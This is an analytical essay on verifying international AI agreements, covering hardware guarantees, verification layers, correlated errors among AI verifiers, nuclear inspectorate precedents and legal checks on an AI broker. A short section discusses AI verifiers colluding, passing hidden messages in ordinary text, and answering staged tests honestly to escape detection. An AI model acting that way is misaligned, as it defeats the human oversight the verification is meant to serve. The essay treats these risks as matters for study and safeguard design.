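In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a small group of "approvers" would have to sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Manufacturers would build the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processors to check the signatures. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists a reliable clock among the processor's requirements.

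A state that rejects an amendment to an ordinary treaty usually keeps the old terms. Here, the chips would lock if the old rules expired before the approvers agreed on new ones, so a state might accept a rule it disliked to avoid losing its computing power.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. If the only approvers are two rival states, a majority requires both, so either could still threaten a shutdown by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in some of its own data centres.

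They also consider these alternatives:

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A large majority of states approves updates | One state cannot block a needed rule | The others can combine against one state |
| Rules can only become looser | Nobody can add restrictions later | The first rules must cover dangers nobody yet understands |
| Expired chips fall back to a limited set of permitted uses | Refusing an update costs less | Engineers would find it very difficult to build at first |
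| The rules restrict future rules | States can rule out some abuses in advance | Ideas such as "fair to every state" are hard to write as code |

No AI approves updates in this design, but Aarne and Petrie expect that updates might have to become more frequent if AI developed very quickly. Governments that had to examine a complicated update every month could be tempted to let an AI broker sign the routine ones. The broker would then hold part of the power to change the rules, so legal control over updates would matter as much as the hardware.

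### Which kind of agreement would last longer?

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement, provided it addressed the dangers. In their simple model of an AI race between two states, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. Racing also has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A state gains by breaking the agreement first only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning.

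If the chips only report, when one state breaks the agreement, the other can detect the breach and start racing immediately. The first state's chance of winning then stays near 50%, and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.68. If the chips enforce rules, a state that had secretly disabled its own restrictions could race while its rival's chips still blocked the same work. If that raised its chance of winning to 80%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08.

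The result depends heavily on how much the states want to win. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough to make cheating attractive. Reporting-only chips also leave both states with a lot of unrestricted computing, so a race could begin suddenly if the agreement failed.

### How ready is the technology?

Baker and colleagues call their six methods "layers" because each, if fully developed, could check compliance largely without relying on the others. The methods cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

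| Layer | What it would provide | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work done | Early versions exist, probably not secure enough against a state |
| Taps on network cables | Samples of data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs | Unsolved technical problems |
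| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Usable with little preparation, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in staff accounts | Usable with little preparation, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the rival's help | Already in use for other agreements |

Relying on security features inside the chips could be very expensive, since states might have to replace their existing chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could work with some existing chips. Methods that rely on staff may weaken as AI does more of the work, because a hidden project would need fewer people who might reveal it.

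Checking and enforcement merge when a chip or server needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working. A verifier that issues the licences can find undeclared data centres, because unlicensed chips stop working, but it can also shut down a declared one by withholding licences. Baker and colleagues describe a way to separate the two powers. A few of the inspected state's own chips would grant the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them, so it would know which chips were running but could not stop them.

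### What a narrow verifier would miss

A critic could object that narrow verifiers create demand for broader ones. If a system checks only large data centres, a cheat can move its work to smaller ones, and the first time this is discovered, the limits on the system will look foolish. Governments gave nuclear inspectors more access, with good reason, after inspectors found Iraq's secret programme.

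Technical progress would add to the pressure to widen inspections. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for the same abilities every year. After three years, a run of 1.25×10^23 operations could produce a model that once needed 10^24. To keep covering such models, the parties would have to lower the limit to an eighth, which would bring many more sites under inspection. Baker and colleagues agree that no fixed limit on computing could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while societies prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap.

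Defenders of narrow design can reply that new tasks need not go to the same system. If governments began to worry about smuggled chips, they could set up a separate verifier for chip shipments, with its own access, its own end date and new consent from every party. A state that refused would look suspicious, but the existing verifier would keep working and no state's chips would lock.

Separate systems could miss violations that one broad system would catch. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a state is cheating. One verifier detects unusual power use and another detects unusual chip purchases, and each clue is five times as likely if the state is cheating. Either clue alone raises the chance of cheating to about 5%, but both together raise it to about 20% if the clues are independent. If each verifier can report only "compliant" or "not compliant", both may reasonably report "compliant".

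Governments could solve much of this problem by allowing slightly longer answers. If each verifier rated its suspicion on a ten-point scale, 200 sites would produce at most about 8,000 bits a year, or roughly one kilobyte, which is still far too little to steal a model. Human analysts could combine the ratings and decide whether to investigate. If governments gave that work to another AI instead, it would draw on every verifier's findings, and the states would again depend on one broad system.

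## Would several competing verifiers prevent dependence on one?

States could avoid relying on a single verifier by having several check the same agreement. Whether this would help depends on which danger concerns them. A verifier can make mistakes, a government or company can take control of it, or states can end up accepting its demands because they cannot replace it.

### Three ways to have more than one

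Two rival states could each run their own verifier on shared data. This protects best against capture, since neither state has to trust a system that the other might have altered. It also means there is no shared verifier that could become indispensable. But when the two systems disagree, the states have no way within this arrangement to tell which one is wrong. Each state would also be letting its rival's software read its records, so both systems would have to run inside sealed facilities.

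A panel of neutral verifiers could vote on each case. Voting mainly reduces error, and it makes capture harder because a state would have to control a majority of the verifiers. But governments could come to depend on the panel as heavily as they would on one verifier.

Competing suppliers would make any one verifier easier to replace. The states would hire one verifier for a fixed term and could then switch to another. In the earlier example, a state that left lost 40 units because it went eight years without verification. If another supplier could take over within six months, the state would lose 2.5 units. The new supplier would need the sensors and past records, so the states would have to own them. They would also have to pay the second supplier while it waited, or it might close.

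### What a vote can achieve

Suppose three verifiers each raise a false alarm at 5% of compliant sites and miss 10% of violations, and their mistakes are independent. A majority then raises a false alarm at about 0.7% of compliant sites, which is the chance that exactly two verifiers err (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) plus the chance that all three do (0.05³). The same calculation for missed violations gives 2.8%. The last column of the table covers the case where one verifier secretly works for the inspected state and always reports "compliant".

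| Votes needed to report a breach | False alarms | Missed violations | Missed violations with one captured verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verifier, no vote | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| One of three | 14% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% | 100% |

Over 2,400 checks of compliant sites a year, a single verifier would raise 120 false alarms and a majority about 17. A unanimous panel would raise one roughly every three years. Governments that feared a false accusation might therefore prefer unanimity, but a unanimous panel would miss more than a quarter of violations, and anyone who captured one verifier could block every finding of a violation. If one vote were enough, a side that captured one verifier could produce an accusation whenever it wanted.

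These results depend on the verifiers making mistakes independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, every voting rule would give 5% false alarms and 10% misses. In an intermediate case, 5% of violations might fool all three verifiers, while each independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total to 10%. A majority would then miss about 5.8% of violations, and adding more verifiers with the same weakness could not bring that below 5%.

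### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Current language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

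Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, which a treaty could address by requiring different suppliers. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

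When verifiers can answer only "compliant" or "not compliant", any two that err on the same case give the same wrong answer, so their independence depends on how often their errors coincide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes close to this. It removes the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy, so independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1. Two verifiers that each miss 10% of violations would both miss the same 1% if they scored 0, but 5.5% if they scored 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause remains unclear.

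Using one AI to audit another has the same problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from other models without an answer key, and the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

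Those models are now well behind the best, but results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because states choosing a verifier would have no answer key to show which model was best.

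Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Predictions that allowed for shared errors accounted for about 97% of the variation in committees' results, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors. Shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require, so negotiators who chose a voting rule from the table above could choose the wrong one.

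Extra voters may add little when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, n voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.4.

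*Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, proposes giving each family of related models one vote, so that a large family can't outvote the rest by repeating one mistake. A treaty could use this rule to stop a state from gaining extra votes by entering five verifiers built on the same base model. But the rule might not be enough, because *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear sign that models of one family made more similar errors than unrelated models did.

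These tests may overstate the problem for treaties. They mostly asked models to answer from what they had learned in training, and developers probably train on much of the same text. Verifiers could instead examine different physical evidence, with one measuring a data centre's power use and another tracing its chip purchases. This would probably make them more independent than using models from different developers would, since two unrelated models that read the same falsified log would both be wrong.

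States could also measure how much the verifiers' errors overlap before relying on a panel. If they staged 200 violations, two verifiers that each miss 10% would both miss about two of the same violations if their errors were independent. If they both missed the same 11, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.5.

### Could the verifiers collude?

Competing AI verifiers might also coordinate their answers. Economists have found that separate pricing programs in simulated markets can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Other researchers have gotten language models to send each other messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Goel and colleagues suggest that similar models might cooperate or scheme together more easily, but they did not test this. These experiments all used artificial settings, and none involved treaty verifiers.

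Collusion would be more dangerous than shared error because it could be limited to the cases that mattered most. Two colluding verifiers would control every majority vote on a panel of three. They might also report staged violations honestly if they recognised them as tests. In *AI 2027*, rival AIs go further and jointly build an enforcer that serves them both.

The states could cut every connection between the verifiers and collect their answers at fixed times in a fixed format. Detecting collusion from the answers alone would still be hard, because two honest verifiers that are both right also give matching answers.

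### Two inspectorates in Argentina and Brazil

Two inspectorates have monitored nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil for three decades. Both countries had learned to enrich uranium, and a former Brazilian president confirmed in 2005 that his country's military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina, according to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. In 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) and signed an agreement for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect all their nuclear material as well.

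Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites for ABACC, and Brazilians check Argentine ones. The countries' laboratories also analyse each other's samples (Feu Alvim, Mafra and Raffo, *Nuclear Verification in Argentina and Brazil*, 1997). The inspectors, 73 of them in 1997, normally work for national authorities and other official bodies, and ABACC calls on them when it needs them. Each country would therefore still have trained people if ABACC closed, which makes ABACC less indispensable than an inspectorate with its own permanent staff. By April 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, most of them with the IAEA, according to Marzo's *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2025).

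The IAEA and ABACC share much of their equipment. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports about forty sets of common procedures for using it, and the agencies plan purchases together. This saves money, but tampering with one shared camera could mislead both. IAEA rules for shared equipment therefore require an analysis of its weak points under joint use, and they require seals to belong either to the IAEA or to both partners.

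ABACC and the IAEA also share evidence but judge it separately. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires each agency to reach "its own independent conclusions". ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection reports, and the two take samples together from the same randomly chosen items, but the IAEA must also make its own measurements. To limit exposure of secrets, a state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive designs on the state's or ABACC's premises instead of taking copies away.

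Marzo, who has served as ABACC's secretary, thinks the IAEA spends too much on keeping its verification independent. He complains that the agency has ignored proposals since the 1990s to make more use of regional inspectorates' findings. His position gives him an interest in the matter, but the two bodies do duplicate work. If the IAEA relied more on ABACC, it could carry out fewer inspections, but it would be more likely to repeat ABACC's mistakes. The IAEA and the European inspectorate, Euratom, tried a compromise from 1992. *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* describes a rule that one person does each job, with quality checks that let both bodies still draw their own conclusions.

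When problems arise, a liaison committee of the two states and both agencies is supposed to discuss them. The agreement requires the committee to meet at least once a year, but NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear threats, dates its ninth meeting to June 2003 and its tenth to December 2008, more than five years later. Disputes over what the agreement means can go to five arbitrators, whose decision binds all four parties. The two states and ABACC together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the fifth.

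The arbitrators cannot review the most important finding, which is a decision by the IAEA's board of member governments that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. The two inspectorates are therefore equal in their daily work but not in a crisis. They are also less separate than they look, because a state that left the bilateral agreement would end both that agreement and the one with the IAEA, although it would still have to accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

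In 2004 the two inspectorates differed over a new Brazilian enrichment plant at Resende. ABACC had already approved an inspection plan, and the IAEA's talks with Brazil started from it, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004). But the IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges, and Brazil wanted to hide their design from competitors. Arms Control Today's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) says IAEA inspectors reportedly saw pipes and valves that October but not other centrifuge parts. Squassoni and Fite describe an apparent compromise under which Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first section but had to redesign the casings for later sections.

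Brazil presumably would not have had to redesign anything if ABACC's approval had been enough. But the dispute was about access, and neither inspectorate has publicly accused Argentina or Brazil of diverting material. Nobody knows what would happen if one inspectorate accused a state of diversion and the other cleared it.

### What plurality costs

Each additional verifier is another place where secrets can leak. If each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years would be about 10% with one verifier and 26% with three. National verifiers carry an extra risk, because the rival that builds the software is also the one that most wants the secrets.

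States could also shop for a favourable verdict. Brazil could point to ABACC's approval while it resisted the IAEA over Resende. If a state could submit whichever of three independent verdicts it liked best, a violation would pass whenever any one verifier missed it, which is 27% of the time in the example. Competition for contracts could also make verifiers lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments could choose which credit-rating agencies to pay, which gave the agencies a reason to give favourable ratings. A verifier that needed both states' consent to renew its contract would have a similar reason to avoid accusing either of them.

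Two national verifiers would often disagree. At the error rates used above, and if their mistakes were independent, they would give different answers about a compliant site 9.5% of the time. That is 228 disputes in 2,400 checks, even if neither state cheated. Governments could not spend weeks negotiating each dispute, so they would soon want a way to break ties.

If the states gave a third AI system the job of settling disagreements between verifiers, it would decide every contested case. The other verifiers would settle only undisputed cases, so the third system would have most of the power of a single verifier, and the states could come to depend on it just as much. They could instead let a disagreement trigger a closer inspection without any verdict. That would resolve many false alarms, but the two systems might also disagree about the new evidence. The United States and China live with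 an unresolved accusation about the seismic events of June 2020, but an agreement that produced several such accusations a year might not survive.

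## Which legal and political limits keep a broker answerable to states?

Technical limits can keep a verifier's role narrow only until someone with authority over it loosens them. States can also restrain a body they have created by letting its mandate lapse, withholding money, overruling its interpretations, appealing to judges or leaving. All of these methods have worked on human institutions, though each has sometimes failed. We can only infer how they would work on an AI broker.

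### Mandates that expire

An expiry clause ends a body's mandate on a fixed date unless its members renew it. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. In March 2024, after the panel had looked into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons, Russia vetoed the renewal, although 13 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed a month later. Eleven governments set up their own monitoring team that October.

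The clause had given a state under investigation the power to dismiss the investigators. An expiry date can also become a formality. In March 1964 the UN Security Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus for three months, and it has kept renewing their mandate for more than 60 years. Governments that had come to rely on an AI verifier might well renew its mandate just as routinely.

Negotiators could reduce the first problem by making the broker's strongest powers expire first. If renewal failed, the broker might immediately lose its power to impose penalties but keep collecting data for two years. A state under investigation could then avoid penalties by refusing to renew, but the broker would still monitor it during those two years.

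### Money and appointments

Members can also restrain a body by choosing its head and approving its budget. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. It supplied more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget. The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement. He attributed the campaign against him to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, two years after reappointing him unanimously. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post.

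His successors had reason to avoid displeasing the states that funded the organization. Where appointments need consensus, a single state can block them, as the United States did until the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had no members left.

An AI broker needs computing power, electricity and a developer to maintain it. Approving the version of the model that does the work is the nearest equivalent to appointing a director. If both states had to approve each new version, either could refuse one it distrusted, but refusing might leave an old version with a known fault in use.

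### New powers only by unanimous consent

The 13 American states had a strict rule of this kind under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Congress could not levy taxes, and when it asked in 1781 for the power to charge a 5% duty on imports, every state had to agree. Rhode Island, with less than 2% of the population, defeated the plan by refusing.

In 1787 reformers stopped trying to amend the Articles of Confederation, which required every state's consent, and wrote a new constitution that would take effect among any nine states that ratified it. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, days after the US Senate voted to cut off trade with it. A unanimity rule gives a small state as much formal power as a large one, but if the other states grow frustrated enough, they can make a new agreement without it.

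The rule also applies only to changes that people recognize as new powers. A majority of the OPCW's members gave its staff the power to name attackers by treating the change as a use of existing authority. A software update could let an AI verifier that reads chip logs also read staff emails, without any change to the treaty's text. A treaty could guard against this by listing the verifier's permitted inputs, outputs and model version, and requiring every party's consent to change any of them.

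### Governments interpreting the treaty together

If states dislike how a tribunal reads their treaty, they can jointly declare what it means. The North American Free Trade Agreement let foreign investors sue governments and entitled them to "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 a tribunal hearing an American timber company's claim against Canada decided this standard went beyond the minimum customary international law requires. In July the trade ministers of Canada, Mexico and the United States issued a joint note saying it did not. The agreement made such notes binding on tribunals.

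The tribunal observed in 2002 that the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. It accepted the note anyway, but found that Canada had failed to meet even the lower standard. Later tribunals followed the note but held that customary law had developed since the 1920s. The ministers had therefore replaced one vague standard with another that someone still had to interpret.

Without a clause like the North American one, the legal force of a joint interpretation is less certain than it used to be. According to *Are Joint Interpretive Agreements Conclusive?* (Zarbiyev, 2024), lawyers long assumed that the parties to a treaty had the final say on its meaning. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that such agreements "are not necessarily legally binding". Zarbiyev thinks the older view rested more on social conditions than on any formal rule, because treaties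 were mostly bargains between two states, with no courts or private beneficiaries to offer a rival reading. A two-state agreement on AI would resemble those older treaties, but its drafters would be wise to state that joint interpretations bind the broker.

The three trade ministers agreed within four months partly because investors were suing all three governments, so a narrower reading helped each of them. Two rivals would seldom share such an interest, and either could keep a reading it liked by declining to sign a note that would change it.

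### Appeals to human judges

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him because he had not had a chance to answer the accusations. The EU sent him a short summary of the reasons and relisted him. The UN had meanwhile appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it removed him from its list in 2012. In 2013 the European court held that none of the allegations justified the freeze.

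The judges had no authority over the Security Council, so they could rule only on how the EU applied the Council's decision. Their ruling still put pressure on the UN to change its procedure. An appeal against an AI verifier might work in the same indirect way, with a national court refusing to enforce a penalty.

Kadi's case took nearly 12 years, in large part because governments would not disclose their evidence. A verifier designed to answer only "compliant" or "not compliant" would leave a judge with even less to review, so the agreement would have to let a few judges, acceptable to both states, open the sealed records.

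### The right to leave

Withdrawal is the only limit a state can use without persuading anyone else. In 2019 the United States left a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of building one. When an agreement has only two parties, either can end it by leaving, so the threat to leave is serious. One small state leaving an agreement among a hundred would have little effect on the broker, and even a large state's threat may not be credible if leaving would do it serious harm.

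### What counts as a human decision?

Politicians have lately offered the simpler safeguard of keeping a person involved. In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge on military AI in two ways. The narrower version, mentioned earlier, covers only the launch of major operations. In the broader version, he said Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported.

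The broader version would cover the choice of a single target, but the narrower one might not. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A general who approved a plan in the morning and let software pick targets for the rest of the day would have been involved in some sense. A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

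An earlier pledge was narrower but firmer. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. This is firmer because a person in control can refuse, while one who is merely involved may only be informed. Washington's attitude might explain the weaker word. At the September summit Xi had urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

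The Shenzhen pledge would not cover an AI verifier's findings, since a verifier does not launch weapons. But a leader could receive its report of a hidden missile site with only minutes to respond and no other source. Whether human approval would limit the verifier would then depend on how readily people reject a machine's findings.

### How often do people overrule a machine?

Override rates alone do not show whether a broker is answerable to states, because people can overrule a machine for bad reasons. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI advice to judges, reports one experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several recent studies that found frequent overrides. In one sentencing study it describes, the defendant's race, age and employment all predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice. Another study found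 that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

How often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice both matter. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures the two separately and counts only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, since someone who already agreed had nothing to overrule.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. If treaty officials reacted as the most experienced radiologists did, they would miss more than half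 of a verifier's mistakes.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check. Showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help, according to the review, and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. A finding from a sealed facility would be among the hardest for an official to check. The review also provides evidence in favor of using AI advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely.

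Other evidence is more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, 2026) compared 236 US military cadets at West Point with members of the public. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than the public did. In a pension-investment experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that people moved only part of the way towards an AI's recommendation and chose which parts to follow. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes.

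These results suggest that training and real responsibility help, though none of the experiments involved a state accusing its rival. They also provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. If officials reviewed only accusations, nobody would recheck a site that the verifier had wrongly cleared.

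Some safeguards can keep human review from becoming a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers clearly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, protecting their careers when they disagree with it, and showing them its confidence and limits when they decide. For a treaty, the staff could add deliberately false findings to the daily queue and publish how many the reviewers caught. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. That would take more time, but a state would learn whether its reviewers were making the final decision or just approving the machine's.

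### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is the most complete design available for testing these limits. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and monitor smaller ones above 10^22 operations. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a director-general would do the daily work.

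| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | The Council, by consensus |
| Allowing a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Changing technical limits | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes the change |
| Changing key limits in an emergency | The director-general alone, for 30 days |
| Finding a breach | The Council |
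| Amending the agreement | The Council, by consensus |

Any party can request an inspection, but China and the United States could each block one on its own territory. MIRI's *Summary*, a guide from the institute that published the draft, says the Council may act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but it could hardly be neutral when one of its two members was accused. All "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and a finding of breach would presumably count as proactive, so either country could veto a finding against itself.

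The draft makes up for this with checks outside the Council. The United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must give both of them all its information, unfiltered. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may also take "Protective Actions". These can include sabotage and military strikes if gentler measures have failed or time is short. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but a party with a seat on the Council could presumably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

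Other states have much less protection. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, even if they object. A Brazilian laboratory would need signatures from both American and Chinese inspectors for a monitored run. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and remain open to Protective Actions. By the four tests, the Council would rule the smaller parties but not its own members.

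Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. They also argue that no state can safely be allowed to leave and build superintelligence, because it would endanger everyone wherever it was built. Readers who share that fear may find it acceptable for states to give up as much control as the design requires.

### Where an AI verifier could enter the draft

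Several jobs in the draft would suit an AI broker, though the draft does not propose one. The technical body has to examine the code and data for every monitored run and work out what thousands of chips are doing. One of its divisions answers researchers' questions about which research is banned and can also modify the definition it is interpreting. An AI that drafted those answers would therefore be filling gaps in the rules and changing them at the same time.

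The director-general can create technical divisions, so they could set up one that relies on AI without amending the treaty. "Fundamental" changes to the governance structure do need an amendment, but lawyers could argue for years over whether an AI adviser whose advice everyone follows counts as one.

The draft clause most likely to stop the AI's role from growing is each Council member's veto over the technical body. Ordinary changes stand if both governments do nothing, so the veto works only if someone notices the changes that need blocking. An AI that proposed 20 changes a week would send the governments more than 1,000 a year. The emergency rule has a safer default, because changes made under it lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Negotiators could apply that default to every change an AI proposes. They would also need to bar the director-general from reissuing a lapsed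 change on day 31, which the emergency rule does not prohibit.

The broker's duty to pass on unfiltered information may matter as much as the veto, because it would let both governments keep analysts who could recognize a bad proposal.

### Control against credibility

Every limit that lets a state stop a broker also lets it escape a promise. In the earlier example of a rising state, B promises to leave A 60 of 100 units a year, and could gain 36 more by breaking that promise. If B lost 20 units a year in trade and goodwill by disabling the broker, it would still gain 16, so A could not rely on the promise.

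If B lost 40 units by disabling the broker, it would be 4 units worse off overall, so the promise would hold. But B would also put up with a biased or faulty broker that made it lose up to 4 units a year. If disabling the broker meant losing 60 units, the promise would be much safer, but B would tolerate yearly losses of up to 24.

A's position is worse. Even if A could switch the broker off without penalty, it would tolerate up to 36 units a year of bad treatment before doing so, because B would take 36 units a year if the broker were gone. A legal right to dismiss the broker is therefore worth little to a state that needs its protection.

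Delaying withdrawal would partly solve this problem. If either state could leave only after 12 months' notice, neither could gain by surprise, and the other would have a year to prepare. This helps more against a sudden betrayal than against a slow shift in power, since B would still be stronger when the year ended. States could also make penalties easy to suspend but monitoring hard to stop. This would weaken the promise, but the other state would see if a penalty was suspended.

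Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or place key AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it if a party withdrew. Either measure would make promises more believable by making withdrawal more dangerous.

| Limit | Who can use it to block the broker | What smaller states risk |
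|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Any state whose vote renewal requires | Losing a service they rely on, over someone else's quarrel |
| Budget | The largest payer | A broker reluctant to accuse that payer |
| Appointments by consensus | Any member | Heavy pressure if they are the one objecting |
| Unanimity for new powers | Any party | A new arrangement that leaves them out |
| Joint interpretation | No state alone | A reading that large states bargained for |
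| Appeal to judges | The judges | Years of cost, and rulings that the strong ignore |
| Human final decision | Whoever employs the reviewers | Having no reviewer of their own |
| Withdrawal | Each state, for itself | Leaving without anyone much noticing |

Small states stand to gain the most from unanimity and courts, and great powers have the strongest reasons to resist both. The draft treaty would let the Council admit more members, which might give some smaller states a say. But each new member could also veto an inspection.
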